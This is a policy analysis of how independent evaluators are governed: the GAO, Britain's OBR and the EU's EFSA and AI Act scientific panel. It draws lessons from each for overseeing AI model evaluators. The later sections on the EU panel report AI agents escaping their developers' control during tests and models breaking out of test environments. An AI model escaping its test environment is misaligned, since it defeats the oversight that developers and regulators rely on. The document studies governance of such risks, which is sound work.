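Walker calls the process illegal. James Lankford, a Republican who voted for Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure it had followed the spirit. Ueland promised to be nonpartisan and to ask the GAO's lawyers when he should stand aside. He would need to ask often, because the GAO audits the budget office and is investigating the dismantling of the foreign aid agency USAID, which he oversaw. He said he had avoided reading the GAO's reports on withheld money so that he would not prejudge them, which also meant he did not have to say whether they were right.

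Strong protection against removal gives a president more reason to appoint a friendly auditor, who could then decide what to audit until 2041. Britain's rule that an opposition MP must consent to the appointment prevents this more reliably than a Senate vote does. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees said that career staff might keep doing rigorous work but lose the credibility that makes it useful. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) cites an analyst who noted that Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they held Congress and the presidency. They would need one of the permitted reasons, and a removal that looked partisan would also make his successor less secure.

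### Why Congress's auditor cannot give orders

In 1985 Congress set yearly ceilings for the federal deficit. If the forecast deficit was too high, the comptroller general, then Charles Bowsher, would work out the necessary spending cuts and report them to the president, who had to order them. Mike Synar, a member of Congress, sued, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court struck the arrangement down by seven votes to two.

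The majority held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who carries out the laws, except by impeachment. Bowsher, the comptroller general, was carrying out a law because his report bound the president, and Congress could remove him by joint resolution. Justice White objected in dissent that Congress had never used this power and could hardly use it without the president's agreement. The majority thought the threat of removal was enough to make him subservient to Congress. This reasoning supports treating an overseer's unused powers as a danger to findings.

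The GAO may still investigate, publish and advise. Applied to AI, the ruling suggests that Congress's own evaluator could report that a model had crossed a danger threshold, but Congress could not make that report automatically halt the model's release. An executive branch official would have to make that decision, much as a separate regulator would under the British business committee's plan. Congress would need to be careful about who takes over the finding. In 1987 it gave the deficit calculation to the president's own budget office, whose head the president can dismiss.

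### Independence on paper and in practice

INTOSAI set out eight principles of independence in its Mexico Declaration of 2007. They cover the legal framework and its application in practice, secure tenure for the head of the office, full discretion within a broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, a right and duty to report, freedom over the content and timing of reports, follow-up on recommendations, and adequate resources that the office manages itself. An AI evaluator could adopt nearly all of them unchanged. Unrestricted access would be the hardest to adopt, since audit offices mostly examine public bodies, whereas an AI evaluator needs access to the property of private companies.

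Many countries have laws protecting audit offices' independence but do not follow them. *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), by the OECD and INTOSAI's development arm, IDI, reports that audit offices' independence has declined in three successive rounds of a global survey, even as legal frameworks have improved in many areas. Governments restrict their budgets, withhold information and interfere in other ways. When the OECD and IDI asked audit offices what strengthened their independence, 58% of the main factors the offices named were informal, such as trust and good working relationships.

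That percentage reflects what auditors mentioned, not how much each factor matters, and offices are not neutral judges of their own independence. The report is more persuasive on how attacks begin. Governments that want to weaken an auditor often attack its credibility first, while public trust in an office makes interfering with it politically risky. Vought's remarks about the GAO fit the first point, and the letter from its former staff fits the second.

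### An AI evaluator under the legislature

If CAISI had belonged to Congress in 2026, the White House could not have removed its director after four days or told it to pause its reports. Its director also would not have worked for a commerce secretary whose job is to promote American industry.

An AI evaluation body outside the executive branch would have less access to intelligence and possibly to models. The executive branch holds the intelligence about cyberattacks and weapons that makes some tests worthwhile, and it can be slow to share. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed the Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) lawsuit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and the GAO did not appeal. Developers, who now provide their models voluntarily, might see less reason to cooperate with a body that has no influence over export licences or government contracts. Congress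 could require them to submit models, but the executive branch would have to enforce the requirement. An outside body would also find it harder to get the government's attention in a crisis than the UK's AISI does in Downing Street.

Legislatures can also defund their own expert bodies. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and stopped funding it in 1995, after a change of majority. Protecting the office's director from removal would not have prevented this. A new AI evaluator, with a small budget and few allies, would be much easier to close than the GAO.

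Britain has more freedom to experiment because it has no equivalent of *Bowsher*. Parliament could make AISI's director an officer of the Commons, with a single long term and complete discretion over findings, and give the institute a legal right to test models. Ministers might then rely on their own advisers and read AISI's reports at the same time as everyone else.

Either country could also leave the testing inside government and give the legislature's auditor the right to read every evaluation, published or not. The auditor would report each year on how many findings officials had held back and whether the published summaries were fair. The NAO and the GAO would have to hire people who understand the tests, but they would not need to run tests themselves or persuade developers to give them access to models. The auditors would expose suppression months late, and the arrangement would fail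 if officials refused to hand over the files, as the White House budget office is accused of doing now.

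## Britain's budget forecaster

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the British economy and government borrowing, and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own budget rules. Before 2010 the Treasury made these forecasts, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, had the final say. A chancellor who assumed slightly faster growth could promise more spending without appearing to borrow more. George Osborne gave the job to the OBR soon after becoming Chancellor in May 2010, and the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 put the arrangement into law.

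The OBR is more like an AI evaluator than an auditor is, because it makes uncertain judgements about the future and works closely with officials whose plans depend on those judgements. Many countries have budget watchdogs, but only those of Belgium and the Netherlands, like the OBR, produce their government's official forecasts, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

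Ministers have a selfish reason to leave the forecasts alone. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, argue that independent budget watchdogs help to reduce what governments pay to borrow. They work for the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that employed a later OBR chair, and governments that set up watchdogs may be more careful with money anyway, which could also explain their lower borrowing costs. But a chancellor who believes the argument will expect lenders to charge more if ministers tamper with the forecasts. A minister who softened a report on an AI model would not face such a quick market reaction.

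### What the government decides

The Treasury writes a charter containing the fiscal rules, for instance that revenue must exceed day-to-day spending in 2029-30. The OBR has "complete discretion" over how it does its work, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial. According to the OBR's website, the charter lets it choose its methods, judgements, research programme and the content of its publications. The OBR can also demand any government information it reasonably needs and require officials to explain it.

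The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* forbids the OBR from considering the effects of alternative policies. It can estimate how much a new tax will raise, but not whether a different tax would raise more. This keeps it out of many party arguments while still letting it publish unwelcome forecasts. In November 2025 it cut its forecast of underlying productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%. In October 2026 its forecast for Chancellor John Healey's first Budget reduced his headroom, the margin by which he was on course to meet his main fiscal rule, from £23.6 billion to £15 billion, according to Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026). The British business committee's plan for AISI similarly separates evidence from decisions.

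A remit can still affect a forecast by telling the forecaster what to assume. The OBR has to base its forecasts on the government's stated policies, including spending cuts that may never happen. WiredGov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) describes a House of Lords committee's complaint in April 2026 that a government can meet its debt rule by promising action that it never takes. Similarly, if an AI evaluator had to assume that a developer's planned safeguards would be in place at launch, it could reach an honest finding about a product that the developer never releases. The OBR must explain its main assumptions in each report, so readers can at least see which promises the forecast depends on.

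Ministers can also avoid scrutiny by not asking for a forecast. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, and the price of government bonds fell sharply. A 2024 Act now requires an OBR assessment to accompany any fiscally significant measures. The equivalent for AI would be a law requiring an evaluation whenever a powerful model is released, whether or not a minister wants one.

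### Appointing and dismissing the forecasters

Three senior members, including the chair, are responsible for the forecasts. The Chancellor appoints them for five years, and each can serve a second term. They must have relevant knowledge or experience, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee must consent to their appointment. Osborne gave MPs this veto because he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body".

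The Chancellor can dismiss a senior member only for reasons such as misconduct, long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness, and again needs the committee's consent. Unlike the OBR's leaders, the director of AISI has no fixed term, no protection from dismissal without cause, and no second body that must consent to their appointment or dismissal.

The protection has gaps. A member who wants a second term needs the Chancellor's goodwill, whereas Britain's auditor general does not. The Chancellor also sets the terms of appointment, and a member can be dismissed for breaking them. Labour, the governing party, holds seven of the committee's eleven seats, so the committee can use its veto only if some Labour MPs are willing to oppose their own Chancellor.

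### Records that outsiders can check

The OBR publishes a log of its contacts with ministers, their political advisers and their private offices. The log cannot prove that nobody applied pressure, but MPs could ask about an unexplained meeting just before a forecast changed. The three members also state each year whether anyone in government has pressed them to change their analysis. In the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), the two remaining members wrote that nobody had. Readers have only the members' word for this, but if the statement were missing one year, people would ask why. An AI evaluator could adopt both practices at almost no cost.

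Part-time non-executive members assess every year whether the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has used its discretion properly. The OBR nominates them and the Chancellor appoints them, so they are not complete outsiders. The law requires at least two, but the OBR had only one for about five months in 2026. One member left in June and the Chancellor did not appoint new ones until November, as ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026) reports.

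### Comparing forecasts with what happened

The OBR must assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines three predictions of government borrowing in 2024-25. Actual borrowing that year was £152 billion.

| Prediction | Predicted borrowing | Spending above prediction | Revenue above prediction | Borrowing above prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
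| July 2020 scenario | £116bn | £216bn | £180bn | £36bn |
| March 2023 forecast | £85bn | £101bn | £35bn | £66bn |
| March 2024 forecast | £87bn | £64bn | about zero | £65bn |

The OBR's March 2024 forecast of borrowing for the year ahead was £65 billion too low, almost entirely because spending was higher than forecast. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than the OBR expected, which raised the cost of debt and welfare. A new government also increased departments' budgets that autumn, which the OBR could not have included because it had to assume existing policy.

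The oldest prediction of borrowing came closest, even though the OBR made it in the first months of the Covid pandemic. It was far too low on both spending and revenue, but the two errors mostly cancelled out, so scoring the OBR on borrowing alone would have rewarded it for luck.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) separates forecast errors caused by unforeseeable shocks and policy changes from those that better models or data could have prevented, and from plain mistakes. It classifies its own errors and has an interest in blaming shocks, but critics can redo the analysis because the old forecasts are public and the outcome data come from the Office for National Statistics. Over 12 years, the OBR's forecasts of growth and borrowing have been about as accurate as the average outside forecaster's. That is reasonable evidence that it does not slant them to suit ministers, though the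 comparison would miss any bias that all forecasters share.

The exercise has led the OBR to adjust its assumptions and some of its inflation equations, after it underestimated how far the 2022 jump in energy prices would feed into wages and other prices.

### The external reviews

The OBR's non-executive members must appoint an expert at least once every five years to review some of its published reports. The OBR must publish the review and put it before Parliament. Because the reports are already out, the review cannot be used to change a forecast.

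Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch forecasting bureau, led the third review, which appeared in February 2025. The OBR says she found that it had come through five years of shocks stronger. She made 11 recommendations about its independence, models and communication. The OBR has since redesigned its yearly comparison of forecasts with outcomes. It also published clearer criteria for when its forecasts include a policy's effect on the economy's long-term capacity. The effect must now reach at least 0.1% of potential output by the forecast's final year.

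The review also led to a change in the OBR's funding. The Act lets the Treasury pay the OBR whatever it "considers appropriate" and attach conditions, so a chancellor could cut the budget after a gloomy forecast. Van Geest recommended fixing the budget several years ahead, and the Treasury agreed to £6.37 million a year until 2027-28. That makes retaliation harder, but the agreement is not legally binding and the amount does not rise with inflation.

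Van Geest knew the work well because she had run one of the few bodies that do the same job. Reviewers from such a small field may be too lenient with colleagues, which is also a risk when audit offices review each other.

### The early release of November 2025

On Budget day, 26 November 2025, the OBR's web developer uploaded its forecast to what everyone involved thought was a private part of its website. The document included details of Chancellor Rachel Reeves's tax plans. According to *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), a study by the National Cyber Security Centre, somebody had been trying the document's web address every minute or so for long stretches since the previous afternoon, probably using an automated program. The first download succeeded at 11:35. Six minutes later Reuters was reporting the tax rises, about two hours before Reeves finished her speech.

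Richard Hughes, who chaired the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), apologised that day and asked its non-executive members to investigate, with help from Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre. They reported on 1 December that two errors in setting up the website had exposed the document, and found no sign that staff had deliberately allowed or helped the release, according to PoliticsHome's *Budget leak worst error in OBR history says investigation*. Hughes resigned the same day, soon after starting his second term.

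The NCSC's longer inquiry confirmed the cause in February 2026, but found at least 24,701 downloads, compared with the 43 counted by the first investigation. The OBR had not been able to get all the records from its hosting company in time. The NCSC also found 16 early downloads of the March 2025 forecast rather than one, and could not check earlier forecasts because the records no longer existed. The investigation by the OBR's own board members identified the cause correctly but badly undercounted the downloads, which is a good reason to have an outsider follow up.

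Hughes's resignation was a form of accountability for the OBR's conduct. The OBR had failed to protect a document that could move financial markets, and the failure would have been just as serious if the forecast had been favourable to Reeves. Hughes took responsibility himself, and there is no public evidence that ministers forced him out. Because he resigned, the Treasury Committee never had to decide whether to consent to his dismissal. Protection against dismissal does little for the head of an evaluation body whom ministers privately persuade to resign.

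### The row about the forecasts

There was a separate argument about what the OBR had told Reeves before the Budget. On 4 November she had warned of bad economic news. The OBR had become gloomier about productivity, but its forecast of 31 October showed that higher wages and inflation would bring in more tax, so she would still have met her main rule with about £4 billion to spare before any new measures. Reeves denied lying about the forecasts, and Coast FM's *OBR chief Richard Hughes resigns after budget leak investigation* quotes a critic who thought the prime minister should have sacked her. The two matters were easy to confuse because, on the day Hughes resigned, a minister condemned the early release and defended Reeves's honesty in the same Commons statement, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts*.

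The press had also speculated that the OBR was helping Reeves by measuring interest rates over a convenient period. The OBR kept quiet until after the Budget, then disclosed its earlier draft forecasts in a letter to the Treasury Committee. David Miles, one of the two remaining senior members, answered questions about the letter the day after Hughes resigned. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he said that the OBR had chosen the period in July. He also defended Reeves's description of the Budget as difficult, since the £4 billion left out about £7 billion for welfare decisions that the government had already reversed. Hughes had drafted the letter before the early release, so the letter was not an attempt to distract from the release.

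The row did show that ministers, who had the OBR's figures for almost four weeks before the public did, could describe them selectively while the OBR felt unable to correct the record. Even the letter went out with the Treasury's agreement, and the Treasury did not want it to set a precedent. Bobby Dean, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked why the OBR could not publish its draft figures alongside every final forecast, and Miles conceded that this might be sensible. An AI developer has a similar advantage when it describes an outside test before the evaluator's report appears. The evaluator should be free to correct a misleading account of its findings immediately, without needing permission from the developer or a minister.

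### A new chair and a slightly smaller task

Miles and his colleague Tom Josephs ran the OBR without a chair for more than seven months. The Treasury did not start recruiting until 20 February 2026, and in June Reeves nominated Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, according to Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* (2026). The Treasury Committee approved him in July and complained about the delay. The committee can reject a candidate but cannot make the Chancellor nominate one, so a law for an AI evaluator should set a deadline for nominations.

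The government also changed the law so that the OBR judges whether the government is meeting its fiscal rules once a year instead of twice, which removed one regular occasion for bad news. But the OBR still publishes two full forecasts a year, and the £23.6 billion figure for headroom came from its March 2026 forecast, when it did not have to make a formal assessment. In *Don’t shoot the messenger* (September 2026), the Treasury Committee rejected calls for fundamental reform and proposed an additional ten-year forecast.

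The OBR lost some visible independence after the early release. It had kept its own website partly to show that it was separate from the government, but on the NCSC's advice it now publishes its main forecasts on the government's site. The Treasury published the March 2026 forecast on its behalf. The change makes sense for an office with 55 staff, and the Treasury could not easily suppress a forecast, because the OBR must also lay it before Parliament. A small AI evaluator that holds instructions for cyberattacks might also need the government's computer security, and it would need a similar guarantee that the government could not use this arrangement to delay a report.

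### What could be scored in an AI evaluator's record

An AI evaluator could adopt the OBR's practices of logging contacts and undergoing external review with few changes. Comparing the evaluator's findings with outcomes is harder, because a warning that leads to a fix may never be tested.

The OBR has a mild form of this problem, since a chancellor may respond to a gloomy forecast by raising taxes. The OBR handles this by forecasting what will happen under existing policy and later separating out the effects of new decisions. An AI evaluator could similarly make each finding about a particular version of a model, with particular safeguards and a stated amount of testing. Others can then check the finding even after the developer has fixed the released product, as long as somebody keeps a copy of the tested version.

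A second team could use that copy to repeat a sample of the tests each year without knowing the original results. If the team often failed to reproduce the evaluator's warnings, the evaluator would have to explain why. The team should also repeat some tests that found nothing, because otherwise the evaluator could protect its record by issuing fewer warnings. Replication measures whether results are reliable, but two teams that use the same poor test will reach the same wrong result.

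Researchers, users and attackers keep finding ways around a model's safeguards after its release, and a reviewer could count how many of these the evaluator had missed. A fair count would exclude flaws outside the evaluator's remit and those the developer introduced later, much as the OBR separates out policy changes. It would also have to allow for testing time, because thousands of users will find flaws that a small team could not find in two weeks.

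Two teams that test the same model separately can estimate how many flaws both have missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 are about half of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws.

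Evaluators could also attach probabilities to predictions that can later be checked, such as that outsiders will publish a way around a model's safeguards within 90 days of release. If an evaluator is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it calls 80% likely should come true. Testing this requires many predictions, because with only ten at 80%, a perfectly calibrated evaluator would still see six or fewer come true about one time in eight. With 100 independent predictions, 60 or fewer would almost never come true by chance, so that result would be good evidence of overconfidence.

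Developers would act on some of these predictions, as they do on warnings, and so make them look wrong. For predictions made only to test calibration, the evaluator could give a sealed copy to the legislature's auditor, who would open it after the 90 days. The evaluator would have to tell the developer at once about anything that suggested a serious danger, even if that distorted the calibration score.

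## European scientific panels and agencies

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) tells the EU whether pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops are dangerous, but it cannot ban or approve them. The European Parliament reviews EFSA's spending and conduct every year. The EU's AI Act partly follows this arrangement by creating a panel of outside scientists who can warn the European Commission about dangerous models.

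### Measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it

The EU founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. Until 1997, the scientific committees that advised the Commission on food worked within departments that were also responsible for farming and industry. That year, a parliamentary inquiry accused the Commission of putting the beef market ahead of public health.

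EFSA's founding law separates risk assessment from risk management. EFSA assesses how likely a substance is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. The Commission and the member states then manage the risk by deciding what to permit. They can consider costs, ethics, tradition and the need for precaution, which EFSA is not supposed to consider.

Risk assessment is not fully separate from risk management. In 2015 EFSA had to set a safe daily intake for the weedkiller glyphosate. In the most sensitive animal studies, 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day had caused no harm. EFSA divided this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The result was 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for someone weighing 70 kilograms. Dividing by 10 each time is a convention about how cautious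 to be, so the assessment includes a small amount of risk management. EFSA discloses the convention, so readers can object to it.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is legally separate from the European Commission and has its own budget and management board. The board chooses the executive director from the Commission's shortlist for a renewable five-year term. The candidate answers questions from members of the European Parliament before being appointed. The board can dismiss the director by majority vote, and the law specifies no grounds for doing so. Panels of outside scientists adopt EFSA's opinions without needing the board's approval. EFSA must publish each opinion together with any minority view. If the Commission's draft decision on a genetically modified food departs from EFSA's opinion, the Commission must explain why.

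### Approving the accounts

Parliament holds EFSA to account mainly through budget discharge, its yearly vote on whether to approve how EFSA spent its money two years earlier. The EU's Court of Auditors first reports on the accounts, and the Council makes a recommendation. Parliament can then grant, postpone or refuse discharge, and it attaches comments that EFSA must act on.

Refusing discharge puts political pressure on an institution, but it does not dismiss anyone or recover any money. Parliament refused discharge to the Commission in December 1998, and the whole Commission resigned three months later, after independent experts had reported on fraud and favouritism. Parliament has also refused discharge to the Council year after year, with little effect.

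Discharge comes too late to change an opinion before publication. But MEPs could misuse it by refusing to approve the accounts of an agency whose opinions they disliked, and Parliament also votes on EFSA's future budgets. In *Reassessing the accountability of EU decentralized agencies*, Peers and Costa want the limits of an agency's mandate settled at the start so that holding the agency to account does not reduce its independence.

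### Conflicts of interest in 2012

On 10 May 2012 Parliament postponed discharge for EFSA's 2010 budget, mainly over conflicts of interest. The chair of EFSA's board, Diána Bánáti, had resigned that week to take a job at the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, a research organisation funded by food and chemical companies. Four years earlier, the head of EFSA's GMO unit had left for Syngenta, which sells genetically modified crops.

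In October the Court of Auditors concluded that none of the four agencies it had examined, EFSA and the agencies for medicines, chemicals and aviation safety, managed conflicts of interest adequately. EFSA and the medicines agency had the most developed rules, while the aviation agency had no policy of its own. The auditors did not assess whether the agencies' scientific opinions were right. Parliament granted EFSA's discharge later that month.

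EFSA had already begun screening experts' declarations of interest more strictly that summer. In 2017 it adopted a two-year cooling-off period for experts who had worked for the food industry, which Parliament had repeatedly asked for, and a 25% cap on the share of an expert's research budget that could come from private money. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found financial conflicts among 46% of EFSA's experts that year, using a broader definition than EFSA's. EFSA was reasonably worried that excluding everyone with industry ties could rule out many of the most knowledgeable scientists, since governments often encourage scientists to work with industry.

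Parliament, the Council and the Commission also agreed in 2012 on a non-binding "Common Approach" to running the EU's agencies. Peers and Costa found that the institutions had not followed it closely enough, citing the negotiations over new rules for Europol.

Parliament seems to have been judging the agencies' conduct in 2012. It postponed discharge for the medicines and environment agencies on the same day. Its complaints about the environment agency included the director's links with Earthwatch, an environmental charity, so MEPs were objecting to more than ties that might make an agency lenient towards business. Parliament also granted EFSA's discharge without requiring it to change any of its opinions.

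Some of the critics did want different opinions. José Bové, the French Green MEP who publicised Bánáti's links with the institute in 2010, was famous for destroying genetically modified crops. His motives do not make the conflict of interest less real, but they are a reason to check whether Parliament would apply the same rule to an expert with ties to the other side, and the Earthwatch complaint suggests that it would.

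### Glyphosate

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. All but one of the member states' experts in the review agreed.

IARC and EFSA examined different evidence. IARC used published research and also considered commercial products that combine glyphosate with other chemicals. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself and used unpublished studies that manufacturers submitted. EU law requires manufacturers to supply such studies, which often follow stricter laboratory protocols than academic work. But outsiders could not check them properly, and the companies that paid for them wanted glyphosate approved. Ninety-six scientists signed a letter criticising how EFSA had weighed the evidence.

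In April 2016 Parliament asked the Commission to arrange an independent review of glyphosate's toxicity and to publish the evidence. In October 2017 it passed a non-binding resolution calling for glyphosate to be phased out by the end of 2022, but member states soon voted to renew the approval for five years. Parliament then set up a special committee to examine how the EU authorises pesticides. Four Green MEPs separately asked EFSA for the manufacturers' cancer studies and sued when it refused to release important parts of them. The EU's General Court ruled in their favour in March 2019.

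The call for a phase-out concerned risk management, where elected politicians may overrule scientists' preferences. The lawsuit concerned access to evidence, and the MEPs would have had the same right to the studies if EFSA had found that glyphosate caused cancer. The request for another review is harder to classify. Parliament would probably not have made it if EFSA had agreed with IARC, which suggests that MEPs were pressing for a different conclusion. But a second review leaves the first on the record for readers to compare. Parliament also kept granting EFSA's discharge throughout the dispute, although many MEPs distrusted its conclusion.

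The EU's 2019 regulation on the transparency of food risk assessment, which has applied since March 2021, dealt with several of the complaints.

- Companies must notify EFSA when they commission a study to support an application. If they leave an unfavourable study out without good reason, EFSA can treat the application as invalid.
- EFSA publishes the studies early and asks whether anyone has other relevant data. Companies can still ask it to keep certain commercial details confidential.
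- The Commission can pay for a study to verify disputed evidence in exceptional cases.

These rules apply whatever a study finds. An AI law could similarly require developers to register their safety tests before running them, so that an evaluator would know if a developer had submitted only those with reassuring results.

The regulation also gave every member state a seat on EFSA's board from 2022, alongside members chosen by the Commission and Parliament and four from consumer, environmental, farming and industry groups. The governments that decide which pesticides to permit now help to choose EFSA's director and set its work programme, though they still cannot vote on its opinions. The reform made EFSA's evidence more open but gave politicians more influence over the organisation.

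In July 2023 EFSA again found no critical concern that would prevent renewal, though it listed gaps in the data. Member states could not agree, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. Despite eight years of criticism, EFSA had not adopted the conclusion many MEPs wanted. Its consistency does not prove it was right, since an evaluator can repeat a mistake.

### The AI Office is the Commission

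The AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models. Unlike EFSA, the office is part of the Commission. Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* quotes the Act's definition, under which every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The office therefore has no board or discharge of its own, and Parliament votes on its spending as part of the Commission's accounts.

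The AI Office has checked since August 2026 whether developers control their largest models properly. Companies with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The office also promotes European AI. The European Commission invites European companies to present their AI products to a network of publicly supported innovation centres. The office thus assesses risks, enforces the law and helps the industry, roughly the combination of tasks that the EU separated after the BSE crisis.

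There is a good argument for keeping assessment close to enforcement. EFSA has to wait for the Commission to act on an opinion, whereas the AI Office can examine a model and then order its developer to fix it. The office can also compel developers to answer questions, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. But if the office decides for political reasons not to act against a developer, it has a motive to find that developer's model safe.

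### Sixty experts

Article 68 of the AI Act provides some separation by creating a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on enforcement, testing methods and which models pose systemic risks (dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole). Its members may not take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

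The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts after an open call. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from the European Free Trade Association countries in its single market, with between one and three from each country if suitable people apply. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser to an MEP, says that member states pressed the Commission into these quotas. Zenner doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models, and wanted people who had tested such models from outside the leading companies.

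Panel members serve for two years and can be reappointed any number of times. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat, which checks for conflicts of interest. The panel's rules of procedure require the secretariat's agreement.

During their term, experts may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including those of close relatives, and the secretariat publishes the declarations. The regulation sets no cooling-off period, so an expert could leave a developer just before joining the panel and return just after leaving it. The ban covers an expert's own contracts but not their employer's. This matters because the panel includes members such as Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the private evaluator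 Apollo Research, and such evaluators work under agreements with developers. Banning everyone from these organisations would remove the practical experience Zenner wanted, so it is probably better to publish the interest and keep the expert away from the affected cases.

The Commission can dismiss an expert for breaking the rules on independence, declarations or confidentiality, but not for disagreeing with it. However, the Commission itself judges whether an expert has broken the rules, and no other body has to consent to the dismissal. It could also use the confidentiality rule as a pretext, for instance to dismiss an expert who told a journalist that the AI Office had ignored a warning. It could more easily remove a troublesome expert by waiting for the expert's two-year term to end, because it does not have to give a reason for choosing somebody else.

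Most of the experts have other jobs, usually at universities, so losing a seat would harm them much less than losing a job would harm a full-time director. That makes them harder to intimidate, but they also have less time for the work.

### How an alert works

The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90 when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The panel can start preparing an alert without permission, but more than half of its 60 members, at least 31, must vote for it.

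Before voting on an alert, the panel may want documents from the developer. The rapporteur, the expert appointed to lead work on a task, can request them if a third of the members (20 people) support the request. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and two other experts can see the documents, so at least 28 of the 31 people voting for an alert would have to rely on what those three were allowed to tell them. Since the Commission appoints rapporteurs and does not have to appoint one for every task, an alert that the panel starts on its own may have no rapporteur to request documents.

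The AI Office has two weeks to deal with an alert once it considers the information complete. It can demand more information from the developer, evaluate the model, request changes or close the alert. It has to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert, which is the more important decision.

Payment also favours work that the Commission wants. Rapporteurs and contributors receive fees for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides none for alerts that the experts begin themselves. This unintentionally discourages alerts, because an expert could spend weeks preparing one unpaid when the same time could go to paid advice.

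The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, except for trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would disclose the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague enough to cover a finding that embarrassed a European developer. Alerts are not on the list of documents to be published. The panel could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, but the Commission could reply that the regulation treats alerts separately and requires them to be sent through a secure channel.

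Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts could have better access to the model than any private evaluator, because the Commission can require the developer to grant it. But the evaluation belongs to the Commission, and Article 92 does not oblige it to publish the result.

### The panel's first six months

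The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control during tests. By then the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies.

The panel next helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office sent the questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported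 incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press.

On 23 November the members met in person for the first time. They discussed the scope of their early work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the AI Office invited them to suggest further topics.

By early December there was no public sign that the panel had issued an alert, but alerts need not be public, so outsiders cannot be sure that it hadn't. Its members may have thought an alert unnecessary because the AI Office was already investigating the incidents. Six months is too short to judge the panel. So far it has helped the Commission ask better questions, but it has not had to contradict the Commission in public.

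The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing Article 68. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office more power over AI products built on a company's own models, including the right to inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. It also requires the office to have adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process. Its only change for the panel, whose experts are supposed to check the office's judgement, is to simplify the fees that member states may have to pay for advice.

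### What EFSA has and the panel lacks

| Link | EFSA | AI Act scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Separate from the Commission | Advisory body with a secretariat from the Commission |
| Questions from Parliament before appointment | The executive director answers them | None required for the chair |
| Experts' terms | Five years, renewable | Two years, renewable |
| Cooling-off period | Two years for many industry ties | None in the regulation |
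| Budget discharge | Its own yearly vote | Part of the Commission's |
| Minority views | Published with the opinion | No rule in the regulation |
| Reply to a finding | The Commission must explain some departures from an opinion | No duty to explain why it closed an alert |

Some of these gaps matter little. The panel's sixty part-time experts have hardly any spending for MEPs to examine, so a separate discharge vote would mostly produce paperwork. Turning the panel into an agency would take years, and Busuioc's interviews suggest that the Commission could still steer it informally.

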